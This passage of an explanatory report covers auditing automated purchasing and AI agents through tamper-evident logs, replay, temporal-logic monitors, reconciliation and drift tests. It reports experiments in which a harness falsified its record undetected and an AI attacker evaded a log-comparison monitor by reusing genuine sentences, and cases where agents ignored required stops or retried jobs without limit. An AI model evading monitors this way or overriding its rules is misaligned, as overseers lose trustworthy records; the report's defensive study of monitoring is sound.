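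The toy hash is too weak for real use, since changing 500 to 403 leaves it at 78. Real logs typically apply a function called SHA-256, which has 2<sup>256</sup> possible results, to the whole entry. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row also has a sequence number. A checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports where it first breaks and whether a row is missing or altered.

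### Orders that never reached the log

A hash chain shows that nobody has altered the entries since an outsider last noted the hash. It can't show that the program recorded every order or that an entry was true when written. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by giving a harness a hash chain over its own record and then making it falsify that record. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness omitted the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

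Zhao proves that a better seal on the log would not help. Suppose that in March an ordering program places three orders, all approved. In a second scenario, it places the same three and a fourth that nobody approved, but does not log the fourth. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and signatures, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer in both scenarios. "Every order had approval" would be wrong in the second and "some order lacked approval" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe answer is that the log can't show whether every order was approved.

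The wholesaler needs a second record that the ordering program doesn't write, such as the supplier's list of orders, and she has to check each record against the other. If an order is on the supplier's list but not in her log, the log is missing an entry. If an entry is in her log but the order isn't on the supplier's list, either the order never arrived or someone invented the entry. If she has a complete list of approvals, a single unapproved order on the supplier's list refutes the claim that staff approved everything. Confirming the claim is harder, because she needs a second record in which any unapproved order would have appeared. The supplier's list wouldn't include an order sent to another supplier, though the bank statement would eventually show the payment.

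Dai and colleagues tested this two-way comparison on coding agents. They logged all traffic between harness and model, every process started and every file changed in a ledger the harness couldn't write to. With its rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On an earlier set, the rules had wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself. An AI attacker that knew the rules also evaded them in all 35 attempts by reusing a genuine sentence from the record, until a one-line fix blocked this method. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes each, so the error rates may not carry over to months of purchasing.

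### Replaying a decision

Replay means rerunning a past decision from its execution record to see whether it gives the same result. For written code, replay can be exact. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends treating the model's output as a recorded input, so that the code around the model runs again but the model's answer comes from the record. A programmer can then run the old price check on the 500 crates and the quote of 19 pounds, see it pass, and try the corrected check on the same figures.

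*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) turns a system's record into a routine test. The tool takes some steps from the record and runs the others with new code. For all six recorded incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. Recording added 23 microseconds per step, but the models were simulated. The method can show that a repair to the code works, but not how a real model would respond to the repaired system.

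The record has to include outside responses because a replay that contacted the supplier would get today's price and might buy another 500 crates of cider. Even a good record can lack data that new code needs. The corrected price check needs an exchange rate, which the old code never requested, so entry 4127 doesn't contain one. The programmer must find the rate for 2 June elsewhere and note that she added it. Khatchadourian likewise says that a replay needs an explicit rule for requests that match nothing in the record.

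Running the model again reproduces its output exactly only under favourable conditions, such as those of the wholesaler's small model. *Causal Agent Replay* also reports exact repetition from a local language model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. When a model runs on a provider's servers, batching can affect rounding, and the provider may change the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, therefore does not promise identical results from such models.

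The best available evidence is then a set of repeated runs, and whether they all agree depends partly on how many there are. Khatchadourian gives the example of a model that returns one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Three runs of this model all agree 73 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.1<sup>3</sup>), while eight runs all agree only 43 per cent of the time.

An investigator who compares only the system's decisions can miss differences in what it did. Claude Sonnet 4 ran each of 50 tasks three times. It reached the same decision in all three runs on 84 per cent of the tasks, but used its tools in the same order on only 26 per cent. In one task, which concerned a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that refers a case to a person. In a live system that call might open a ticket, so runs with the same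 decision could differ in their transactions.

Recording the random seed doesn't guarantee a faithful replay. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in a simulated world of phone and shopping apps. With the original settings, 42 matched on printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were trivial differences in the text about expired logins; without the comparison of printed text, the figures were 66 and 70. But in one case that had passed every check under both methods, the same password-reset request then got the same response and stored different data, because the two generators had reached different points in their sequences. Recording the random values the program drew would be safer than recording only the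 seed.

### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, combine permission, recording and replay in one formal design. A planner, usually a language model, proposes an action. A gateway allows or denies it, an "effector" carries it out, and a recorder logs each step. A run consists of a contract setting out what the system may do, a trace of events, and a replay context with the versions, seeds and outside responses. The run is valid if its parts are well formed and meet five conditions:

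1. The run begins with a signed permission under a contract that is in force and that nobody has revoked.
2. Before every action with an outside effect, the gateway allowed an action of that kind.
3. Nothing that follows from a denied request has an effect.
4. The signatures and the hash chain verify, and the events are in order.
5. A hash stored with each event matches the versions, seeds and captured inputs in the replay context.

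All five concern events in the trace, so an order that bypassed the trace would violate none of them. Rhodes and Kang assume that the trace is complete and show how a firm could meet that assumption. Only the effector has the password for placing orders, and before placing each one, it must wait for the recorder to confirm that it has stored an entry. Every order then has an entry, unless the password leaks. But if the effector crashes after the recorder replies and before it places the order, the trace will contain an order that the supplier never received, so the wholesaler would still need the supplier's list.

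Rhodes and Kang, who both work for a company called AlphaBitCore, tested a prototype on a single machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 65.9 per cent on a minimal task that had taken 4.1 milliseconds and 4.4 per cent on a batch of 50 parallel tasks that had taken 61.2. The added time is nearly constant, so the percentage depends mostly on how long the task took without it, and a wholesaler who places a few orders a day would not notice the delay. The prototype also rejected every altered trace and every recorded bypass of the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each attack. Rhodes and Kang say that this result follows from the construction and confirms only that the mechanism works. An effect that leaves no event at all is a harder case, and they assumed that it would not occur.

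*Hearsay*, a paper by university researchers, instead looks for omissions after the run. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Storage, privacy and secrecy

The trace itself takes up little space. Rhodes and Kang report about 1.1 kilobytes, compressed, for a run with eight events, or 330 megabytes for a month at 10,000 runs a day. Their measurements exclude the captured inputs, which they say could add ten to a hundred times as much for an agent that reads long documents. (An earlier passage of the preprint contradicts this by counting those inputs within the 1.1 kilobytes.) Even at a hundred times as much, the inputs would take up about 33 gigabytes a month, so most firms could afford to keep everything.

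Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. A complete record of a loan decision contains the applicant's income, debts and address, and a second copy could also be stolen. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adopts one compromise, in which the firm keeps the sensitive material and lodges only its hash with an outsider. The outsider can later confirm that a document is unchanged without having held it. Short items need a secret random number mixed in before they are hashed. Without it, if incomes are in whole hundreds up to 100,000 euros, a computer can quickly hash all of the roughly 1,000 possibilities and see which one matches.

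*aiAuthZ* describes a way to erase personal data without breaking the chain. Each row's hash covers the decision and a digest of the contents, but not the encrypted contents. When the retention period ends, the system erases the contents and adds an entry recording the erasure, and the chain still verifies. The firm can then prove that it refused a loan on a certain day, but can no longer replay the refusal or find out whether the model received the wrong income figure.

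A lender that treats its model's weights as a trade secret can give an auditor a hash of them without revealing them. But replaying a decision requires the weights themselves, so somebody has to keep every version that made a decision.

Zhao suggests that the second record hold only the fields that the rule requires. For the wholesaler's three rules, these are the supplier, the price with its currency, the approval number and the time. The wholesaler could keep these fields for years and delete the model's inputs much sooner. She could still find an old order that broke a rule, but she might not be able to work out why the program placed it.

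## Checking each transaction against written rules

A computer can check an order against the wholesaler's rules only after someone rewrites them in terms of fields that the execution record contains. "No order exceeds 10,000 euros" sounds complete, but a programmer would need to know more before turning it into code. Does the limit include delivery and tax? May an order cost exactly 10,000 euros? Which day's exchange rate applies to a price in pounds? A checkable version might be:

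(quantity × unit price + delivery + tax), in euros at the previous day's central bank rate ≤ 10,000

If the exchange rate is missing, the program can't evaluate the formula and should refuse the order. A check that passes any order it can't evaluate would let through the first order in any new currency.

The rule about approved suppliers needs a list of them and a way to match each order to a supplier on it. The match should use a registration number because names are unreliable, as the Vietnamese bank found when its software dropped the accents.

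The programmer then needs test cases. Tuan and Sanyal generate at least two for each regulation, one where the agent should apply the regulation and one where it should detect and reject a violation. If the regulation contains a number, they add cases just above and just below it. At 1.15 euros to the pound, a total of 8,695 pounds should pass the wholesaler's check and 8,696 should fail. The faulty check that ignored the currency would pass both.

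Automatically generated tests leave some rules unchecked. In Tuan and Sanyal's trial, tests derived from a structured description of an industry and its rules covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements, against 33.1 per cent for tests built around invented users. The first method's advantage over asking a language model for tests was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Somebody should therefore check the specification for rules that no test covers.

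### Rules about sequences

A spending limit can be checked one order at a time, but checking the rule "each approval covers one order" requires knowing about earlier orders. Suppose staff also approve amounts for large purchases, including 9,000 euros for cider under approval number A-905. The program orders that amount, gets no confirmation before it times out, and places the same order again under the same approval. Both orders are under the 10,000-euro limit, but the second breaks the approval rule.

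In plain words, the rule is that whenever the program places an order, staff must already have given the approval it cites, and no earlier order may have cited the same approval. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, can express this in one line:

□(order(x) → ◊⁻approve(x) ∧ ¬◊⁻order(x))

Here x is the approval number, □ means "always", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ◊⁻ means "at some earlier point". "Earlier" has to exclude the present event, or every order would count as its own duplicate.

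A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks events against such rules while the system runs. For this rule, it can keep one list of the approvals staff have given and another of those that orders have used, so it doesn't have to reread the whole log at each step.

| Event | 10,000-euro limit | One order per approval | Monitor's lists afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve 9,000 euros, A-905 | – | – | Given: A-905. Used: none |
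| Program orders 9,000 euros under A-905 | Pass | Pass: given and unused | Given: A-905. Used: A-905 |
| Time limit expires | – | – | No change |
| Program orders 9,000 euros under A-905 | Pass | **Violation**: already used | No change |

A monitor that sits between the program and the supplier can block the second order before it is sent, but one that only reads the log can only raise an alarm.

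The result depends on what counts as an order. A program with request keys can safely resend an order under its original key, but a monitor that counted each attempt as a new order would block this harmless retry. The programmer could instead count only instructions with a new key, or only confirmations from the supplier. If only confirmations count, the log contains no orders when the time limit expires, so the monitor allows the second attempt. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) makes the general point that there may be several reasonable ways to turn one run into a list of events, and monitors that use different lists can disagree about whether the run broke a rule. The paper recommends defining the conversion as carefully as the rule.

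Divergence also includes required transactions that are missing, which are harder to monitor. Suppose the wholesaler adds a rule that every approval must lead to an order. A monitor could never report a violation, since the order might still arrive tomorrow. With a deadline the rule becomes checkable:

□(approve(x) → ◊<sub>≤24h</sub> order(x))

The new symbol means "at some point in the next 24 hours". The monitor starts a timer at each approval and reports a violation if the timer runs out before the required event happens.

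Some rules require the monitor to keep totals. To enforce the daily limit per supplier that the two brewery orders got around, a monitor can add up the day's orders to each supplier and reject any that would take the total over 10,000 euros. Barke and Murali give a similar example, in which a shopping agent's purchases each look fine but together exceed the customer's budget.

### Comparing a log with the permitted process

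A monitor with separate rules reports only violations of those rules. Conformance checking instead compares a log with a model of the whole permitted process and measures how far the log departs from it. If the wholesaler's process is approve, order, receive, pay, and the log for one purchase contains only order and pay, conformance checking shows that the approval and receipt steps are missing.

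The usual method is to find an alignment, which pairs events in the log with steps in the process and leaves gaps where they don't match.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log** | – | order | – | pay |
| **Process** | approve | order | receive | pay |
| **Cost** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each gap costs 1, so this alignment costs 2, and no other alignment is cheaper. The worst possible alignment matches nothing. It skips both events in the log and all four steps in the process, at a cost of 6. Fitness is 1 minus the lowest cost divided by the worst cost:

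1 − 2/6 = 0.67

A log that follows the process exactly has a fitness of 1. The alignment also identifies the missing steps, here the approval and the receipt of goods. Either the wholesaler paid for goods that nobody approved or received, or both steps happened and nobody logged them. The score is the same in both cases, so an investigator has to find out whether the log is complete.

The score is also a poor measure of how serious a departure is.

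| Log | Lowest cost | Worst cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| order, pay | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| approve, order, pay, receive | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |
| approve, order, order, receive, pay | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |

Paying a trusted supplier a day before delivery may be harmless, yet it scores lower than a duplicate order for 9,000 euros. Each mistake also lowers the score less in a longer process. If the process had 20 steps and only the approval were missing, fitness would be 1 − 1/39, or 0.97. An analyst can raise the penalty for skipping an approval, but then the score depends on the penalties she chose. For a single purchase, the alignment is more useful than the score.

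Conformance checking has the main advantage that it can find departures nobody thought to forbid. If a "change supplier's bank account" event appears between the order and pay steps, it matches no step in the model and shows up as a gap. A monitor would need a rule about bank accounts to catch it. But a basic process model covers only the sequence of steps, not amounts, so a payment of 90,000 euros for a 9,000-euro order would have perfect fitness.

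### Comparing both sides' records

A monitor and a conformance check can both give the wrong result if they use the same incomplete list of events. Suppose the networking software beneath the ordering program resends messages automatically. The program places one order, the networking software sends it twice, and a supplier that doesn't support request keys accepts both copies. The second order appears only in the supplier's records, so the monitor checks one order against one approval and passes it. The log contains the expected sequence of approve, order, receive, pay, so the conformance check gives it a fitness of 1.

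Reconciliation compares an organisation's records with those of the other party to each transaction. A program pairs the entries by a shared reference and then compares the quantity, price, currency and date. Here is part of an invented comparison:

| Reference | Wholesaler's records | Supplier's records | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1 order, 9,000 euros | 2 orders, 9,000 euros each | Duplicate |
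| 502 | 300 crates | 330 crates | Quantities differ |
| 503 | 30 June, 23:58 | 1 July, 00:01 | Same order, recorded on different days |
| 504 | 1 order | None | Order lost or not yet recorded |

The other two methods would also miss the error in the 330 crates if the program sent an order for 300 and the supplier's clerk typed 330, because everything on the wholesaler's side would be correct. Order 503 is correct, but a program that compared each day's orders separately would report one missing on each side. Reconciliation programs therefore usually allow small differences in time, though too long an allowance could hide a real duplicate by pairing two separate orders.

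Comparing totals is quicker but less reliable, because errors can cancel out. If the supplier records a 9,000-euro order as 6,000 and a 3,000-euro order as 6,000, the totals still match at 12,000.

Reconciliation also misses some errors, such as an order that staff never approved. Both parties will record that order identically, so only the approval rule will catch it. Reconciliation also usually happens after the supplier has accepted the order, which is too late to prevent the transaction. Since each method misses errors that another would find, the wholesaler has good reason to use all three.

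### Monitors for AI agents

A program like the wholesaler's puts the price in a price field, where a monitor can read it. A language-model agent may disclose a customer's address in the middle of a sentence, and the monitor must recognise the text as an address before applying any rule about it.

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) address this problem in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*. Their monitor, C-Trace, checks four duties drawn from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law:

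- Some uses of personal data require the person's prior consent.
- The agent may use data only for purposes declared in advance.
- It may use only the kinds of data that the purpose requires.
- After a person has asked for erasure, it may no longer disclose her data.

C-Trace intercepts each message and tool call, labels it with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves, and then forwards it, removes the unnecessary data or blocks it. If a customer writes that she consented to marketing yesterday and the agent tries to send her a marketing email, C-Trace blocks the email unless the application's own opt-in mechanism recorded her consent.

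Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace with agents for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank. Each agent faced 400 dialogues that tried to provoke a violation and 100 harmless ones. The researchers set the agents up to carry out requests without refusing, so that the results would measure the monitor and not the model's caution. Without a monitor, the shop and bank agents violated the consent rule in every dialogue designed to provoke a violation of it. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that detects personal data in individual messages, let nearly all of these violations through because it doesn't track earlier events.

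With accurate labels, C-Trace stopped every violation and raised no false alarms. Kahani and colleagues say this tests the logic of the rules under ideal conditions and doesn't guarantee the same performance in use. When they randomly deleted 10 per cent of the data labels, C-Trace missed up to 12 per cent of one type of violation. When they added wrong labels at the same rate, up to 16 per cent of harmless dialogues caused false alarms. With half the labels deleted, C-Trace missed 60 per cent of the bank agent's erasure violations. Checking the rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, negligible compared with a call to a language model. A firm that wants to improve such a monitor should therefore work on the labelling first.

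*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses rules that have not yet been written in a formal language. Agents increasingly use "skills", packages of instructions and tools whose documentation may require, for example, that the agent validate a file before using it. A language model translates such requirements into simple temporal rules. Ordinary code then checks the agent's run against these rules using a solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies the step responsible.

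Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 did not. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which apply rules to each proposed action, and with a language model that read the whole run and gave a verdict.

| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
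| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

This is a strong result for rules about sequences of actions. On two other sets of tests, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL was only slightly ahead of its best competitor. Its false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would also be a nuisance for a business whose agents rarely break rules, because most alarms would be false.

VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, including 4.05 seconds to translate the rules and 0.27 to check them. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for reuse, which would remove most of the delay.

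VIGIL's misses had a common cause. In one run, the agent called a script that was supposed to create an encrypted archive. The script created an unencrypted one, then immediately deleted the original file without first running the integrity check that the rules required. VIGIL detected only the call to the script, so it missed what the script did.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills that companies and developers had published. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 of them as violations. Some were the agent's fault. Under the documentation for a set of Databricks skills, the agent had to stop if a tool was missing or out of date, but it carried on after the version check failed. In other cases the written rules were incomplete. NVIDIA's skills had no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to an expensive cluster of graphics processors, a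 problem NVIDIA acknowledged. The external tools in this trial were dummies, so VIGIL never had to stop a real transaction.

Barke and Murali's essay contains no experiments, but it sets out a wider programme in which developers also check an agent's instructions and tools before it runs. Suppose an agent is told to issue refunds after customers return their goods, but none of its tools can report whether a return has arrived. A monitor would have to block every refund or let them all through unchecked. A developer can find this gap before deployment by listing the facts each rule needs and the tool that supplies each fact.

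In Barke and Murali's main example of a monitor, an agent tries to refund an order whose return status is "not shipped". The rule requires the status to be "received", so the monitor blocks the refund, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead. They add that such facts can go out of date. A supplier's quote from this morning may no longer hold this afternoon, so a rule may need to specify how recent the evidence must be.

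A rule covers only the events it mentions. If a rule requires an agent to read an email before replying, the agent can read the email, leak a password and then reply without breaking the rule. One defence is to forbid every action that the specification does not expressly allow. The developer must then list every legitimate action in advance, which Progent's results suggest is difficult. All 47 of its false alarms were harmless actions missing from its list.

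### Signed payment mandates

The wholesaler's monitor protects her only if the agent can't bypass it, and it gives the supplier no proof that she approved an order. Payment companies are developing an arrangement in which the buyer signs a digital statement of what the agent may do, and the seller and payment companies check it themselves.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is one such system. It calls the signed statements mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, explains that each mandate starts as "open", with the buyer's limits, and becomes "closed" when it authorises one specific purchase. For the wholesaler, a purchase might go like this:

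1. She signs an open Checkout Mandate for up to 500 crates of cider and an open Payment Mandate for up to 9,000 euros.
2. Her agent assembles an order for 450 crates at 19 euros each, and the supplier returns it with his own signature.
3. The agent produces a closed Checkout Mandate containing a hash of the signed order, and a closed Payment Mandate for 8,550 euros tied to that order.
4. The supplier verifies the Checkout Mandate, while the payment companies receive the Payment Mandate.

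If anyone changes 450 crates to 480 after the supplier signs, the hash no longer matches. If the agent agrees to pay 9,500 euros, the closed mandate exceeds the limit in the open one, and whoever checks the two together can refuse the payment. AP2's specification also requires the seller to return a receipt when accepting or rejecting the Checkout Mandate, which gives the wholesaler another record to reconcile. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how a related shopping standard carries these documents, has the buyer's side sign a copy of the order that already contains the seller's signature, so neither party can easily claim to have agreed to different terms.

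A mandate does not replace the rule of one order per approval, because a valid signature remains valid when someone presents it twice. Somebody must still keep a list of used mandates, as the monitor did for approvals. A mandate also cannot show that a purchase was sensible. If the wholesaler meant to buy 50 crates but signed for 500, the mandate proves only that she authorised 500.

The design is still changing. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes an earlier version with "intent" and "cart" mandates instead of the current pair. Version 0.2 added purchases made while the buyer is absent, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard has also contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google for recording what a user approved. Kaushik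 presents the two as complementary, since AP2 defines how a buyer gives permission and Verifiable Intent lets others verify it. Verifiable Intent can also show the seller and the card issuer different parts of the record, so that neither learns more about the buyer than necessary. In April both proposals still had to go through FIDO's standards process, in a working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa.

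AP2's competitors include Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), published on 1 October, advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. In September, McConvey (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were trying to make the various systems work together. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive writes that it is still unresolved who is really behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

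### Fair prices and faulty translations

All these methods need a rule that a machine can apply, and some of the wholesaler's intentions are hard to write as one. Suppose she wants the program to "pay a fair price". A programmer could require each price to be within 10 per cent of the previous one. But after a bad apple harvest, a fair price for cider might be 30 per cent higher, and the rule would block it. The rule would also let a supplier raise his price by 9 per cent with each order and almost double it in eight orders, since 1.09<sup>8</sup> is 1.99.

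Requiring the lowest of three quotes avoids both problems, but it fails if the suppliers keep their prices high together, as the learning programs did in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. It may also favour a supplier whose cider is cheap because it is about to spoil.

A language model could also judge whether each price is fair. Barke and Murali discuss this kind of test using the examples of "rotten food" and a "busy intersection", whose meaning depends on the time and place. Language models make such judgements easy to obtain, but their answers are hard to trust. If the model misjudges a price, the monitor can give the wrong result even when it applies its temporal rules perfectly. Barke and Murali suggest treating the judgement as a probability, or as a conclusion that later evidence can overturn, but they know of no general framework for combining these approaches.

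The wholesaler can often replace the question of what is fair with a rule about who decides. For example, it can require staff to approve any price more than 10 per cent above the lowest of three quotes. A monitor can check this rule exactly, because it only has to compare numbers and look for an earlier approval. But the rule achieves little if staff approve every request without reviewing it, and some purchases at unfair prices will fall within the 10 per cent limit and so won't count as divergences.

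Even a rule that is easy to formalise can go wrong in translation. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, the documentation restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar. The language model left out the word "bulk", and VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. That error blocked harmless behaviour, but a bad translation can also let violations through. Here are two plausible mistranslations of "each approval covers one order", alongside the correct version:

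| Translation | Approve 1, order 1, order 1 again | Approve 1, approve 2, order 1, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every order needs an earlier approval with the same number | Pass (wrong) | Pass |
| After an order, no further order until a new approval | Violation | Violation (wrong) |
| Every order needs an earlier approval that no other order has used | Violation | Pass |

VIGIL accepts a translated rule only if its terms match actions and values that occur in the run. This check rejects rules containing actions the language model invented, but it wouldn't catch either mistranslation here, because both refer only to real events.

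Writing a rule several times can also expose mistakes. Kahani and colleagues wrote their four GDPR rules in three programming and rule languages. They compared versions over 400 runs in one test and 720 in another, and the results always agreed. This is good evidence that the versions express the same rules, but all three could share a misreading of the law. Kahani and colleagues call their reading one reasonable interpretation. They also gave a language model the text of the law and asked it to judge a sample of violations. Its judgments agreed with their test in 88 per cent of cases overall, but in only 71 per cent of those about consent. They attribute the lower figure to ambiguity about when the law requires consent.

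The person who wrote the rule can check its translation in practice by looking at short example runs like those in the table. The wholesaler may not be able to read temporal logic, but she can tell immediately that two approvals followed by two orders are fine.

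## Finding divergence across many transactions

One refused loan does not show whether a bank's model broke a rule against considering the applicant's ethnicity, but many decisions together can provide evidence. If the bank approves 60 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group and 45 per cent from another, and the two groups have similar incomes and debts, then ethnicity or something closely tied to it probably influenced some of the refusals, though the approval rates alone don't show which ones.

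Other divergences would be obvious in a single transaction if anyone looked at it, but there are too many transactions to look at. Suppose a lender decides a million applications a year. A learned model reads each applicant's payslip and passes the income figure to written code. The lender's specification forbids any decision based on a wrong figure. To check a decision, an employee has to compare the payslip with the execution record, which takes ten minutes. Checking all million decisions would take about 167,000 hours.

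### How many transactions to check

If the model misreads 1 payslip in 1,000, a randomly chosen decision has a 0.999 chance of being sound, and 300 of them have a 0.999<sup>300</sup> = 0.74 chance of all being sound. The lender therefore has a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one divergence in 300 checks. In 3,000 checks, which take 500 hours, the chance is 95 per cent.

The same calculation limits what a clean result can prove. If staff check 3,000 decisions and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 applicants in a million decisions, because at that rate one sample in 20 would come out clean by chance. Staff can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean checks. To lower it to 100 applicants in a million, they would need 30,000 clean checks.

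Random checks are also inefficient if the divergences cluster. Suppose 2 per cent of payslips come from a payroll company with an unusual layout, and the model misreads 5 per cent of these and none of the others. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. Sixty random checks would have a 6 per cent chance of finding a misreading, but 60 checks of that company's payslips would have a 95 per cent chance.

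This is the argument for risk-based sampling, in which staff check more of the transactions that seem likely to be wrong. If they check only those, they will never find a problem they didn't expect, so part of the sample should stay random. They also have to calculate the error rate for each group separately. Say they check 1,000 of the 20,000 payslips with the odd layout and find 50 errors, then check 2,000 of the other 980,000 and find none. They should estimate 1,000 errors a year among the odd payslips, plus anything from none to about 1,470 among the rest. If they combined the samples and divided 50 by 3,000, they would wrongly estimate nearly 17,000 errors a year.

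### Two tests for a shift

Staff can also watch for changes in the transactions as a whole. Testing for these changes takes little work because no one needs to know which transactions were correct.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of transactions in each category now with the share in an earlier period:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

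Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the wholesaler's program used to place mostly small orders and now places many more large ones.

| Size of order | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Large | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.30** |

By a common rule of thumb, an index above 0.2 is a significant shift. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, says that financial firms monitor this index more than any other measure, but that the threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rates. How strongly a given index value indicates a change depends on the number of orders. With ten categories and 100 orders in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 and a value above 0.2 about a third of the time. With 100,000 orders in each period, an index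 of 0.05 would be overwhelming evidence of a change, but it would fall below the threshold.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes turning the index into a formal statistical test, so that a bank could choose its rate of false alarms. It also warns that one small category can dominate the result. A category that grows from 0.1 to 5 per cent of orders adds 0.19 to the index by itself, almost enough to trigger an alarm.

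The index misses any change within a category. If large orders grow from 80 pallets to 120, they still count as large orders. It also misses changes in what the right decision would be. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a model that scores people in debt, whose scores may stay stable while inflation makes the same people less able to pay.

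A cumulative-sum chart follows the transactions in sequence and adds up small excesses. Suppose orders have averaged 40 pallets, and the wholesaler wants to know quickly if the average rises to 50. She takes the midpoint, 45, and updates a running sum S after each order of x pallets:

S = max(0, previous S + x − 45)

She investigates when S exceeds 20. If every order is exactly 50 pallets, S grows by 5 each time and passes 20 at the fifth order. Real orders vary, but the result can be much the same:

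| Order | Pallets | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 7 |
| 2 | 47 | 9 |
| 3 | 55 | 19 |
| 4 | 44 | 18 |
| 5 | 53 | 26 (alarm) |

If order sizes normally have a standard deviation of 10 pallets, about two-thirds of ordinary orders fall between 30 and 50, so none of these orders would stand out by itself.

The threshold of 20 is a choice too. With that much variation, and assuming order sizes follow a bell curve and don't depend on one another, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 39 orders and catches the rise after four or five on average. A threshold of 40 reduces false alarms to about one in 340 orders, but the chart then takes about eight orders to catch the rise. The better threshold depends on how bad an unnecessary investigation is compared with a few more oversized orders.

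This chart would miss a fall in order size, so the wholesaler needs a second chart that adds up shortfalls. It is also poor at detecting a rise to 44 pallets, which is still below the midpoint, or a program that starts alternating between 30 and 50.

A heatwave could set off both tests while every order obeyed the wholesaler's rules, so a shift does not by itself show a divergence. An alarm is a reason to check some of the recent orders against those rules. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence against rare violations, because one forbidden order in a thousand hardly changes the index.

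### When most alarms are false

The lender could instead use a detector that flags individual payslips the model may have misread. Suppose 100 decisions in a million are divergent, and the detector flags 95 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the sound ones. It would correctly flag 95 decisions and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 sound ones. Even with this accuracy, fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be real, and staff who check the first hundred and find nothing will be tempted to stop reading carefully.

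Catching more of the divergent decisions would barely help. Even a detector that caught all 100 would leave staff with about 100 false alarms for each real alert. If the lender could cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, about half the alerts would be real.

A remedy that takes less work is to review alerts in stages. For example, the lender might have a program that compares the income figure with the applicant's bank statement, confirming 90 per cent of real alerts and wrongly confirming 2 per cent of false ones.

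| | Divergent | Sound | Share divergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the bank statement | 86 | 200 | 30% |

Staff now have 286 files to read, which takes about 48 hours instead of nearly 1,700, but the lender misses 14 of the 100 divergent decisions instead of 5. Staff should also read a random sample of the alerts that the program discards, or nobody will notice if it starts discarding more real ones.

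Staged review works because the bank statement is separate evidence from the scan. If the lender had used another model to reread the same smudged scan, both models might have misread it in the same way, and the extra stage would have confirmed the detector's mistakes.

False alarms also become more common when a firm monitors many things at once. If 22 independent tests each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day, at least one will go off on about 20 per cent of days. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows this problem in a simulated mental-health classifier with 22 inputs. Occasional alerts appeared before any drift began and were unrelated to the amount of drift that followed. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive results that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the monitors that worked without access to the correct answers gave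 a reliable signal.

### Waiting for the correct answers

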